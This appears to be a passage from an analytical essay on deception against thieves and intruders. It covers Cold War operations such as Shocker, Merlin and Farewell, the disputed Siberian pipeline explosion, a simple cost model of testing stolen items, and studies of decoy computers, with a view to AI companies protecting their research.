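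The evidence that Cassidy's documents led to Novichok is weak. Wise discusses both GJ and Novichok, and Wikiwand's *Operation Shocker* notes that he "implies" a connection, but the fact that Novichok came later does not show that the documents led to it. The United States was producing nerve agents in the 1960s, so the Soviets already had reason enough to develop their own. The American files might help settle the matter, but when Wise asked for them, the Army first told him it had no record of the case, then found the file and refused to release it.

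There is no strong evidence that the deception worked. Soviet officers kept meeting Cassidy, so the FBI knew that they trusted him, but this did not show what chemists in Moscow were doing with the formula. The chemists might have spent years on GJ, or they might have tested it, found the fault and used whatever else they had learned. Without a source in the Soviet laboratories, the Americans would have had trouble telling these outcomes apart.

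The deception also seems to have had conflicting aims. According to the account in Lobster, it was meant both to convince the Soviets that the American chemical weapons programme was large and to lead their scientists down a dead end. A rival that believes it is behind has good reason to spend more on the whole field, and only some of that money will go to the dead end.

Another American deception carried the same risk. The FBI used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet officer working for the Americans, to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme it had publicly ended. The Soviet leadership stepped up its biological weapons work in January 1973, about when these reports arrived. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The timing makes the question reasonable but does not prove that the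 reports caused the increase.

### Operation Merlin

In early 2000 the CIA sent a Russian émigré engineer to Vienna with plans for part of a nuclear weapon. The agency had put a flaw in the design and hoped the Iranians would use it, disrupting their nuclear work. The engineer, whom the CIA called Merlin, had trouble finding the Iranians' address, as AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports. He delivered the plans, and an Iranian official left Vienna within days, probably taking them home.

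The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in his book *State of War*. His central charge, according to Business Insider's *Here's The Story Of A Spectacular CIA Screw-Up*, was that the CIA might have helped Iran. The Iranians already had nuclear blueprints from a Pakistani scientist, so they could compare them with the CIA's, find the flaw and learn from the parts that were correct. Risen also wrote that the Russian noticed a flaw himself, which suggested that Iranian engineers could too.

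More details emerged in 2015, when a jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking information about the operation. These details weaken part of the criticism of it. According to Consortium News' *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin* (2015), CIA cables and Merlin's testimony indicate that he noticed a mismatch between the drawings and the accompanying parts list, not the planted flaw. The mismatch could still have made the Iranians doubt his story, and Merlin himself never believed that they would be deceived.

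Other evidence from the trial supports Risen's larger concern. The CIA and a national laboratory had worked to make the drawings look Russian, partly by leaving gaps like those that might arise in a programme where each specialist knew only one part of the work. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling Merlin meets Curveball* notes that preparing the first offer took three and a half years. Yet a red team, a group that plays the adversary, was able to use the material within five months. If Iran's engineers were equally capable, the flaw might have delayed them by only a few months, and they would still have had the correct parts. They may have been less capable, and there is little public evidence of what they did with the drawings.

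The government's reply was mainly about the leak. According to DW, prosecutors argued that Sterling had put lives at risk and compromised efforts to deter Iran's nuclear plans. On this view, the operation was a legitimate attempt to slow a dangerous programme, and disclosing it caused the harm. That may be a good argument against leaking, but it leaves open whether Iran could have found the flaw and used the rest.

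The trial also made genuine evidence about Iran easier to doubt. In an opinion piece by a critic of the prosecution, Common Dreams (2015) predicted that international inspectors would probably have to re-examine American claims about Iranian weapons work. The concern is reasonable, because an inspector who finds a suspicious drawing in Iran now has to consider whether the CIA put it there.

### Good enough to use

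Shocker and Merlin both relied on technical material that specialists would examine closely. Those specialists would have immediately rejected a nerve agent that did not kill or a weapon design full of basic errors. The material therefore had to be mostly right, and the rival could benefit from the parts that were. Finding the flaw might also teach the rival's engineers something about what does not work.

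The true information in GARBO's reports was less dangerous to give away than technical secrets are. The location of a division may be valuable for only a few days, so MI5 could send it and rely on delay to make it harmless. A correct chemical process or design principle can stay useful for years, so a technical deceiver usually has fewer harmless truths to offer. The rival can also test what it receives in a laboratory.

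The British did carry out one technical deception that largely avoided this problem. From June 1941 until the end of the war, their agents misled the Germans about the nets that protected merchant ships from torpedoes. The nets worked by catching a torpedo's tail, but the agents disguised this and made the nets sound less effective than they were. Masterman believed that the Germans never learned the principle, although ships fitted with the nets visited neutral ports full of German agents. The Germans could have adopted a fairly simple countermeasure if they had learned how the nets worked.

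The agents did not have to hand over a working design, because the British wanted only to stop the Germans from adapting their torpedoes. Misdescribing one's own technology gives away less than supplying a product for the rival to build. It is also less ambitious, since it protects the defender's existing advantage and does not try to damage the rival's programme.

### When the intruder chooses what to read

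A company has much less control over how much truth it gives an intruder than a double agent's handlers have over what they send, because the intruder chooses what to read on the research server. The Twenty Committee could cross out three-quarters of a report before it left the building. A company cannot do this on its working network, where the intruder may copy the whole folder that contains a planted document. It can control what it gives away only by first confining the intruder to a place that holds nothing but approved files.

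Those files then have to remain convincing as the intruder browses them. When a double agent could not answer a question, he could change the subject or claim that he had been unable to get near the place. If an agent was pressed about troops in East Anglia, one of MI5's tricks was to have him report rumours from Scotland and offer to go there. An intruder browsing a server gets no such explanation for a gap, and a missing set of experiment logs may look suspicious. The company does share one advantage with Cassidy, which is that an intruder who finds a document by searching for it has less reason to think that somebody wanted it found.

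An AI company probably can't control the rival's other sources. The rival can learn from employees who change jobs, from business partners, and from competitors working on similar problems. The company may not even control its own network, as the second intruder at the Office of Personnel Management showed. Wartime Britain was far better isolated, but it still had to contend with OSTRO, a man in Portugal or Spain who sold the Germans reports from imaginary agents in England. MI5 worried that he might happen to guess the true invasion area.

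The company can get some feedback from its own logs. Like the questions the Germans sent to their agents, the intruder's searches may reveal what the rival wants and what it does not yet know. But the logs do not show what the rival's researchers believe. MI5 could follow a report to Berlin because British codebreakers were reading German messages. A company has nothing comparable, though its government might have a source in the rival's laboratory or be able to intercept its communications. Without that help, even a promising sign is ambiguous. If the intruder returns to look for more files about a false training recipe, the rival may be preparing to use the recipe, or it may have already tried it and be looking for the reason it failed.

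## Farewell: doctored technology fed to Soviet collectors

By January 1982 the CIA knew which Western technology Soviet spies still hoped to steal, and it decided to let them steal altered versions. The list came from a KGB officer whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell, and the operation took his name. Within weeks the West lost contact with him, which removed its best chance of finding out whether the Soviets trusted what they stole. Much of the operation's fame comes from a huge pipeline explosion that it may not have caused.

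### The KGB's shopping list

The main first-hand account is *Duping the Soviets*, an article by Gus Weiss that a CIA journal published in 1996. Weiss was an economist on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the American president. He devised the plan to alter the technology, so he knew the operation well but also had reason to describe it as a success.

In his account, Soviet leaders expanded the theft of Western science and technology in 1970 because their industry was falling behind. They put a new part of the KGB, Directorate T, in charge. Its officers abroad, called Line X, worked from lists of requirements that committees in Moscow sent them. During the 1970s they took advantage of friendlier relations with the United States. When a 100-person agricultural delegation visited, American officials knew or suspected that about a third were intelligence officers. At Boeing,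 a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

Weiss and a few colleagues suspected a coordinated effort but could not persuade the intelligence agencies, which wanted evidence. They saw occasional successes. In one, the Commerce Department discovered that Line X had set up a dummy company to buy an embargoed computer, and officials intercepted the shipping container and filled it with sandbags and a rude note. The KGB didn't get the computer, but it learned when it opened the container that its dummy company had been discovered.

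The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel who evaluated the material Line X collected. In 1981 he began supplying French intelligence with Directorate T's files. Weiss puts the total at 4,000 documents, though some later accounts say 4,000 pages. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa that July, and the CIA soon had the material.

The files named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. They also showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. The unmet requirements indicated what the KGB would try to steal next.

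The Americans did not control every route to Moscow, however. About half of Line X's material came through East European services, especially the East German and Czech ones, according to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), a retelling in a journal for former intelligence officers.

### Weiss's proposal

In January 1982, Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the Americans supply the products on the wish list themselves, after altering them so that they "would appear genuine but would later fail". Casey and Reagan both liked the plan. According to Oleson, some senior CIA officials were sceptical, and the task force that carried out the plan bypassed them.

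The CIA's staff compared the wish list with export licence applications and other intelligence to work out where Line X would look, then placed altered products there. American companies helped prepare them. The FBI handled the work inside the United States, and the CIA handled it abroad. In one story, which Oleson takes from the historian Derek Leebaert, the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept a modified chip-testing machine in Rotterdam. The machine was meant to work properly for the first few months.

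Those months of good service built Soviet trust in the machine, as feed material builds trust in a double agent. They also made the flaw hard to find, since an engineer who inspected the machine on arrival would see it working. The drawback was that the Soviets got several months of real use and a chance to copy the sound parts.

Weiss writes that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He says the Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. He adds that the programme "was never detected".

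### Losing the source

At about the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in Moscow and wounded a woman who was with him. His contact knew only that he had missed a meeting in February 1982. A Soviet court sentenced him to twelve years for the killing. According to Oleson, a careless letter he wrote to his wife from prison led the KGB to interrogate him about spying, and he was executed in January 1983. Weiss also gives 1983, but the French defence library's catalogue entry for Nart and Debain (2013), *L'affaire Farewell*, gives 1985 as the year of his death.

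Vetrov was ideally placed to report on the deception. His job was to evaluate stolen technology, so he might have seen complaints when a chip failed, or a memo warning that the Americans had tampered with it. The CIA had him as a source while it was planning the operation, an equivalent of MI5's decrypted German messages, but lost him almost as soon as the operation began.

The CIA could still count the products that Line X took, but the count would not show whether they went into a factory or onto a test bench. Even an equipment failure would have been hard to interpret. Weiss himself describes Soviet plants as badly organised, with poor quality control, so a turbine could fail there even if the CIA had not tampered with it.

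Vetrov's arrest also gave the KGB a way to limit the damage. Once it knew which files he had passed on, it could work out which requirements the West had seen and check later deliveries of those items more carefully. It had no such reason to suspect anything Line X had stolen before 1981.

### The end of Line X

The affair ended in mass expulsions. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief allied governments and their intelligence services on Line X. In Weiss's account, this led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Oleson counts 47 expulsions from France and 150 from other countries, and says the KGB withdrew 200 more officers before anyone could arrest or expel them.

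The governments could have expelled the same people using only the names in Vetrov's files, even if the CIA had never altered any chips. The expulsions removed many of the thieves who would have carried altered products to Moscow, so the deception through Line X had perhaps a year or two to work.

Waiting also gave the Soviets time to steal more. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the Cold War reported that Soviet operatives acquired more than 30,000 samples of Western equipment, weapons and components, along with over 400,000 documents, in about five years. That is about 500 samples a month. If theft continued at anything like this rate after the summer of 1981, the Soviets collected thousands of genuine items while the West knew the names of the people stealing them. Some of the delay was probably useful, because investigators needed time to trace the officers' sources. The expulsion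 was still incomplete, because some officers of the separate military intelligence service escaped exposure.

### What the operation achieved

The evidence is strongest for the parts of the programme that involved false information. In March 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), officials told the trade magazine Aviation Week about a deception covering 15 to 20 military programmes, including the stealth fighter and missile defence. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* adds that the Pentagon had been misstating technical data for more than two years, misleading Congress and the public as well as the Soviets. These reports appeared while the deception was under way and did not depend on Weiss's recollections.

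The main witnesses on altered products are Weiss and Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with him on the National Security Council staff. Reed published his account in a 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*. He said that nobody had written memoranda of the discussions about how to use Vetrov's material, which the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* calls unfortunate. Weiss's notes cite a 1995 book by Peter Schweizer and a conversation with NASA's administrator. He may have cited published work because he could not cite secret files, but readers can't tell how much of his list he knew firsthand.

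| Claimed effect | Who makes the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The West expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources | Weiss; Oleson gives higher figures | Strong. The accounts broadly agree, and mass expulsions are hard to invent |
| The Pentagon spread false data about its weapons | Weiss; officials speaking to Aviation Week | Good for the attempt. Nobody has shown how far it misled Soviet designers |
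| The CIA got altered products to Line X | Weiss; Reed | Fair. Two insiders agree, but without documents |
| Altered chips, turbines and plans disrupted Soviet equipment and factories | Weiss | Weak. He names no factory and gives no dates |
| The Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected | Weiss, citing NASA's administrator | Weak as evidence of harm. The shuttle flew successfully, without a crew, in 1988 |
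| The Soviets came to distrust everything they had stolen | Reed; the columnist William Safire | Weak. It conflicts with Weiss's statement that nobody detected the operation |

So many people have retold the operation that it can look better supported than it is. Several of their accounts in effect rest on one witness, Weiss. Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, and in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) he credited Weiss's campaign with helping to win the Cold War. Reed learned the cause of the pipeline explosion from Weiss. Oleson draws on Safire, Reed and a magazine writer who had access to Weiss's private papers.

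In 1996 Weiss claimed less for Farewell than his admirers later did. He pointed to falling oil prices, the American defence build-up and an already floundering Soviet economy, and suggested that historians might give Farewell a footnote.

### The pipeline explosion

Reed's memoir made the operation famous. In his version, the Soviets wanted software to run the pumps, turbines and valves of a gas pipeline from Siberia. The United States refused to sell it, so the KGB sent someone to steal it from a Canadian supplier. Vetrov's files had alerted the Americans, who altered the software with Canadian help. It ran normally at first, then raised the pressure beyond what the pipe's joints and welds could bear.

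Reed wrote that the result, in the summer of 1982, was "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". American satellites detected it, and the command that watches for attacks on North America feared a missile launch or a small nuclear device. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, which reported on the memoir before its publication.

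Reed remembered a puzzling event and Weiss's reassurance, but did not know the cause until Weiss told him some twenty years later, while Reed was writing the book. Weiss died in November 2003, before it came out. His own article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but neither sabotaged software nor an explosion. Perhaps the CIA would not let him describe these in 1996, though it did let him describe the sabotage of chips and factories.

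#### A KGB veteran's explanation

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in Siberia's Tyumen region in 1982, called the story "rubbish" when The Moscow Times interviewed him in March 2004. He did remember an explosion about 50 kilometres from the city of Tobolsk, but he said it happened in April. A government commission had blamed the builders for leaving out a bend that would have helped the pipe withstand changes in temperature, and for not weighting the pipe down in the marsh.

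Pchelintsev said the pipe rose out of the ground and expanded on a warm day. It shrank in the cold of the night and snapped, and a spark lit the gas. The flames ignited a second pipeline 12 metres away. Pilots saw the fire from the air, but it hurt nobody. Workers repaired both lines within a day, during which the industrial city of Chelyabinsk had no gas. The damaged lines were not part of the new pipeline to Western Europe, and Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

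As a retired KGB officer, Pchelintsev has an obvious motive for denying that the CIA fooled the KGB, and Reed replied that nobody should trust the findings of a Soviet commission. But Pchelintsev's explanation is specific, involves an ordinary kind of accident, and does not require the Soviets to have been running stolen software.

#### Dates that do not fit

The published dates range from April to the end of October. Reed said summer, some versions give June, and the National Security Archive says around Halloween.

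Reed also told an interviewer that the altered software ran for four or five months before the sabotage took effect. Weiss proposed the plan only in January, so it could not have caused an explosion in April. For an explosion at the end of August, the Soviets would have had to install the software by the end of April. That would have left less than four months for the Americans to get approval, alter the software and arrange for its theft, and for the Soviets to check it and put it into service. An explosion on Halloween would have allowed two more months.

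A later date still leaves it unclear which pipeline exploded. According to Duhaime (2023), in *Cold War*, construction of the export line to Western Europe began in mid-1982, workers had laid all the pipe by July 1983, and the first gas reached Europe in January 1984. If those dates are right, the line carried no gas to Europe in 1982. The explosion might have been on an older, domestic line, but then it would not have cut off the export earnings that Reed gives as a target, and it could not have cost the Soviets the billions in sales to the West that Oleson says they lost.

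#### Missing evidence

*Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982* (dont_shog_me_bro, 2019) is a pseudonymous user's question on an online forum, and the reply gathers much of the published evidence. It quotes a 2011 article by Zakhmatov, Glushkova and Kryagich, based on the experience of an expert who repaired Soviet gas pipelines between 1980 and 1982. The expert helped deal with all the major accidents of those years and had heard nothing of the alleged 1982 explosion. Staff ran the pipelines mostly by hand, and computer control arrived only at the end of the 1990s. Relief valves would have released excess pressure whatever the pumps were doing. The article also rejects the reported force of three kilotons, on the grounds that escaping gas cannot explode with such power in the open.

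Even if a computer did control the pumps, experts think the Americans would have found it almost impossible to hide sabotage code in the simple software of 1982, according to Inside Story's discussion of the political scientist Thomas Rid's book on cyber war.

Rid also found no press reports of the explosion from 1982, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the April explosion that Pchelintsev described had also stayed out of the news for 22 years. The lack of American documents is stronger evidence. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, tells the story as fact but says it had found no government documents about the explosion and relied largely on Reed. It had filed requests for them. Oleson writes that, as of 2024, the government had released nothing to confirm the story.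 The CIA cleared Reed's book for publication, but it reviews such books for secrets, not accuracy.

Reed himself became less certain. In October 2010 he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the CIA had certainly run a major campaign to alter technology bound for the Soviet Union. He said there might have been an explosion with some other cause, and said of the sabotage, "Whether it was true or not I do not know."

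The April accident probably happened much as Pchelintsev described it, and the CIA probably sent altered technology to the Soviets. Nothing public connects the two except what Weiss told Reed, so the explosion should not count as evidence that doctored technology works.

### Could the plan succeed even if exposed?

Weiss argued that the operation would "succeed even if compromised", because if a double agent told the KGB about the plan, the suspicious Soviets would probably "question and reject everything Line X collected". Oleson quotes another version of the argument, in which the Soviets would "test and retest" each unit, with delays and recriminations. These two responses would harm the Soviets to very different degrees.

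Let *V* be the value to the rival of a sound stolen item, *L* the loss from using a doctored one, *f* the share of items that are doctored, and *c* the cost of a reliable test. If the rival uses everything untested, an average item is worth

(1 − *f*)*V* − *fL*.

If it tests every item and discards the doctored ones, an average item is worth

(1 − *f*)*V* − *c*.

The rival gets nothing if it stops using stolen items. Suppose a genuine item is worth *V* = 10, a doctored one causes a loss of *L* = 30, and a fraction *f* = 0.1 of items are doctored. Using items untested is then worth 9 − 3 = 6 per item, while testing them first is worth 8 if a test costs 1 and 4 if it costs 5. The rival should test when the cost of a test, *c*, is less than *fL*, which is 3 here. It will therefore check every item if a test costs 1, but accept occasional losses if a test costs 5.

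Without a test, the rival should stop using stolen items only when *f* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *L*), which is 25 per cent here. The Americans could hardly have reached that share across everything the Soviets stole, because they would have had to add some 10,000 doctored samples to the 30,000 genuine ones. They might have reached it within a narrow category, such as one type of control software from one supplier.

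The threshold depends on how much damage a doctored item can do. If *L* were 90, the rival should stop once 10 per cent of what it steals is false. If *L* were 5, as it might be for a misleading document that wastes a few weeks, the rival could continue until two-thirds was false. Suspicion is therefore most useful against a rival that puts stolen parts into machines whose failure would be very expensive.

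#### Fear of more doctoring than there is

These figures pose a problem for Weiss. Before the rival learns of the plan, it uses everything untested and gets 6 per item. If it then learns the true share and has the cheap test, it gets 8, so exposure helps it. If it has only the expensive test, it keeps using everything untested and still gets 6. Accurate knowledge of the doctoring can't make a sensible rival worse off, because it can always continue as before.

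Exposure hurts the rival only if it overestimates the doctored share. Suppose only 1 per cent of items are doctored but the rival, having found one, fears that 30 per cent are. Using the items untested would be worth 9.9 − 0.3 = 9.6 per item, but the rival thinks it would be worth −2, so it looks for an alternative.

| Test available to the rival | What it does | Real value per item | Harm done by its suspicion |
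|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stops using stolen items | 0 | 9.6 |
| Reliable, costing 5 | Tests everything | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Reliable, costing 1 | Tests everything | 8.9 | 0.7 |

Weiss's prediction that the Soviets would reject everything belongs in the first row, where the defender causes severe harm with very few doctored items. In the last row, the rival spends a little on inspection and keeps nearly all the benefit of its theft.

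A rival that can test items will also discover if it has been too fearful. If 1 per cent of items are doctored and it tests 20 at random, all 20 will pass about 82 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent were doctored, all 20 would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 5 per test, the rival spends 100, the value of ten sound items, to learn that most of its haul is probably safe. It would still want to test the most important items individually, since a clever defender would not pick items to doctor at random.

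#### How the Soviets could have responded

The Soviets could test at least some of what they stole. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran whom The Moscow Times interviewed, said the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases. Nikolai Brusnitsin, a general and former deputy chairman of the Soviet State Technical Commission, described several kinds of tampering that Soviet inspectors had found in imported computers. According to Rid's summary of Brusnitsin's book, quoted in a forum reply to dont_shog_me_bro, some devices tracked where a computer went, others relayed data, and others destroyed the computer's software and memory. One computer, which a West German firm had sold to a Soviet shoe factory, contained a virus.

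There is no sign that these discoveries led the Soviets to give up imported computers, let alone all stolen technology. The discoveries may have had nothing to do with Farewell, but they show that Soviet officials knew Western governments might tamper with equipment and had people checking for it. A flaw that appeared only after several months would have been harder to catch. The Soviets could still have compared copies from different sources, or run one copy for a year before relying on the rest, though that would have delayed them by a year. Designs can be easier to check than machines, as the CIA's red team showed with the Merlin drawings.

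Weiss says the Soviets never detected the programme, but Reed says they eventually realised they had been stealing "bogus technology" and could not tell which of the technology they had stolen was sound. Oleson adds that Aldrich Ames told the KGB the Americans might be feeding it false data about the space shuttle. Ames began spying only in 1985, so his warning could not have affected the first years of the operation.

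The harm from hidden flaws and the harm from distrust also tend not to occur together. While the Soviets trusted the stolen chips, a flawed one could fail in a missile, but they had no reason to reject good ones. Once they distrusted the chips, they might have thrown away good ones, but they would have been less likely to put a flawed one in a missile. An operation could cause one harm and then the other, but nobody should credit it with the full effect of both over the same period.

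If the aim is to create distrust, a defender might need to doctor very little and could instead let the rival hear that it had doctored some technology. But rumours are easy to spread, so the rival should discount them, and the defender would probably have to let it find a few real examples. The 1986 reports about false Pentagon data could have created such distrust, whether or not anyone intended it.

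Suspicion can also spread to the defender's allies. Mitterrand came to believe that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share his material with the Americans. Weiss says this belief, which he calls mistaken, led Mitterrand to dismiss the head of the French service that had run Vetrov.

Exposure therefore harms a rival, as Weiss claims, only when the rival has no practical way to test what it has stolen, stands to lose a great deal from a single failure, and believes that far more of the stolen material is false than really is. A rival that can easily test the material will do so and keep stealing. For a laboratory that has stolen an AI training recipe, the test might be a small training run, and the harm from exposure would depend heavily on how reliably such a run revealed the flaw.

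## Decoy systems and how well they work

Researchers have run several controlled trials of decoy computers, which nobody could do for the Farewell operation. They can have professional attackers target copies of the same network, with and without decoys, and count the break-ins. They can also warn some of the attackers about decoys, to test something like Weiss's claim that a deception may work even after the other side hears of it.

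Because a decoy has no legitimate users, its alarms are easy to interpret. The American think tank FDD (2021) gives the example of a security team that receives two alerts. One is for unusual activity on the account of Smith, an employee, and the team must decide whether to investigate and then whether anything is wrong. The other is for activity on the account of Jones, who doesn't exist, so any activity there indicates a breach.

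Suppose a company's servers receive 10,000 logins a day, one of them by an intruder. An alarm that always detects the intruder, but also goes off for one legitimate login in 1,000, will give about ten false alarms a day and one true one. A decoy account might give one false alarm a month, when an administrator opens it by mistake.

*CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency published its first guidance on decoys in September 2026. One of its officials recommended them as a cheap and reliable way to detect an intruder who is already inside. Organisations struggle to notice intruders who use valid passwords and the network's own tools (gHale, 2026, *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*), which is how OPM's second intruder got in.

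### Building a decoy

The simplest decoys only respond to network scans. They cost little and an intruder can't use them to attack anyone, but they also reveal little about what the intruder would do. A more elaborate decoy runs a real operating system and lets the intruder log in, look around and install tools. The defender learns much more from it, but the intruder gains a working computer that could be used in attacks. Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), in *SoK*, describe this conflict between realism and safety as a long-standing paradox of decoy design. Some designers hoped to resolve it by using language models to imitate a real machine's replies.

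The decoy also needs signs that people use it. MITRE calls these "pocket litter", after the receipts and letters a spy carries to support a false identity. On a computer, they include documents, user accounts and browser history. A decoy research server at an AI company might need failed experiments, abandoned code and complaints about the queue for the computing cluster. Somebody would have to keep adding to these, since a server looks odd if nobody has saved a file on it for three weeks.

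The defender has to record what the intruder does and keep the recording hidden. If the logs are on the decoy, an intruder who takes full control of the machine can read or delete them. It is safer to capture the traffic from outside and send a copy of every command to another machine.

Finally, the decoy must not become a base for attacking others. The standard security control described in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* calls for isolating decoys so that malicious code doesn't spread to working systems. The defender will usually restrict outgoing connections too, but an intruder who can't reach anything outside may guess that the system is a decoy.

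### Stoll and Cheswick

In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer looking after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, investigated a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and found an intruder. *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Stoll's book about the case, describes how the man used the laboratory's machines to look for military secrets. The intruder rarely stayed connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call, so Stoll filled a directory with invented documents about a missile defence network. The intruder stayed to read them, and the engineers traced him to Hannover in West Germany. He was one of a group selling what they found to the KGB.

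The documents only had to hold the intruder's interest while the engineers worked, so it would not have mattered if the KGB had later decided they were worthless.

In January 1991 an intruder tried to obtain the password file from a computer at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. Bill Cheswick, who ran the machine, sent him a fake one. According to Cheswick's paper *An Evening with Berferd* (1992), Cheswick first impersonated the computer by hand, typing the replies it might have given. He had to make up facts about the machine on the spot and keep to them later. He and his colleagues then built a confined environment where they could watch the intruder work. They kept him occupied for several months and learned about his methods and his interest in military targets.

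Both deceptions worked, but each took a great deal of skilled attention to deceive one intruder. Modern decoys are appealing partly because they can run mostly unattended.

### Waiting for an intruder or moving one

Most decoys sit among real machines. When an intruder touches one, it can reveal them, even if the defender did not know about them and however they got in. In the weekly calculation for watching an intruder, such decoys reduce *q*, the chance of a theft by an unseen route. If OPM had placed good decoys near its background files, it might have noticed its second intruder before July 2014.

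A defender can also move a known intruder into a decoy, as MITRE did, but it still needs decoys elsewhere on its network to detect others.

To move an intruder into a decoy, the defender must recognise the intruder at each connection, which may come from a new address or use another employee's password. The decoy must also match what the intruder has already seen, so the move is much easier in the first few minutes of a break-in than months later. A hacker who has been reading a company's research servers for five months will expect to find last week's files where they were.

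Automated versions of this idea are about twenty years old. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2005 design that sent suspicious traffic to a monitored copy of the service under attack. A 2014 design sent attackers to a decoy containing false information when they tried to use a flaw the defender had already repaired.

### The Tularosa experiment

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa Study, in which 139 professional red teamers tried to break into a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of them.

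Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of the network, which contained 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which replied to scans almost as real machines would but resisted every attack. The researchers also told some participants with decoys and some without that "There may be deception on the network". They assigned people at random to the resulting four groups.

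| Group | People analysed | Average successful exploits reported | Average alerts from one common attack on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes. There was evidence that 13 people in the groups without decoys stole files, compared with six in the groups with them. The paper's discussion calls this difference significant, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

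Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. This result was fairly easy to achieve, because decoys made up half the network and a single packet was enough to trigger an alarm. Of the commands that named a target, 52 per cent named a decoy, about the share expected from choosing machines at random. The participants evidently couldn't tell decoys from real machines, but they weren't especially drawn to the decoys.

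Decoys can attract attackers if they look like easy targets. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier trial with a three-person red team on a working research network. Decoys made up 19 per cent of the machines but drew 83 per cent of the attacks, so an average decoy drew about 20 times as many as an average real machine. The team had concentrated on what seemed to be old, vulnerable computers. When the attacks failed, its members blamed their typing or their tools.

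#### The effect of a warning

In the Tularosa Study, participants who faced decoys and had been warned that there might be deception generally did worst. With one popular attack tool, they targeted 3.4 decoys on average, compared with 1.7 for those without a warning. They set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because some went looking for the trick. One wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception".

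Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that participant also mistook several real machines for decoys. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

The warning did not help on every measure. Among attackers who faced decoys, 11 of the 30 who were warned tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of the 30 who were not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warned attackers had made less progress. They may also have become better at avoiding suspicious machines.

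The warning had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although a few people were convinced by it. One complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere" on a network that had no decoys. The researchers thought the simulated network may have been too tidy, whereas a real one has many unexplained faults that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps.

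These findings give some support to Weiss's argument about exposure, since suspicion harmed attackers who had no easy way to test whether a machine was real and only a day to work one out. But a company that announces its decoys will find it harder to persuade an intruder that a false training recipe is genuine.

*The Moonraker Study* (2020), a separate experiment, tested deception on the attacked computers themselves and found that it was effective at preventing participants from completing a data-theft task. Ferguson-Walter reports that participants who faced the deception spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines. She leads research on defensive deception at the NSA and favours wider use of decoys, but she acknowledges the limits of these studies.

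### The British trials

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been studying whether ordinary organisations will run decoys well, which a laboratory experiment can't show. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes the trials, which involve 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The NCSC concluded that decoys can give early warning and useful intelligence, but it also found that their results were hard to measure. The published findings don't include an estimate of how many intrusions the decoys revealed or prevented.

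The most practical finding was that a badly configured decoy may miss an intruder, or even give one a way into the network. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* emphasises the NCSC's warning about a false sense of security. An organisation whose decoys have raised no alerts for a year may have had no intruders, or may have put the decoys in the wrong place.

Nine in ten of the organisations preferred not to say publicly that they used decoys. The Tularosa results suggest that some of them are losing a benefit by keeping quiet, at least if they use decoys only to detect and slow down intruders. The centre wants far more evidence and plans to deploy at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet, 20,000 inside private networks and 200,000 in cloud systems. It also plans to use two million honeytokens, a form of canary data.

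### When the intruder is an AI agent

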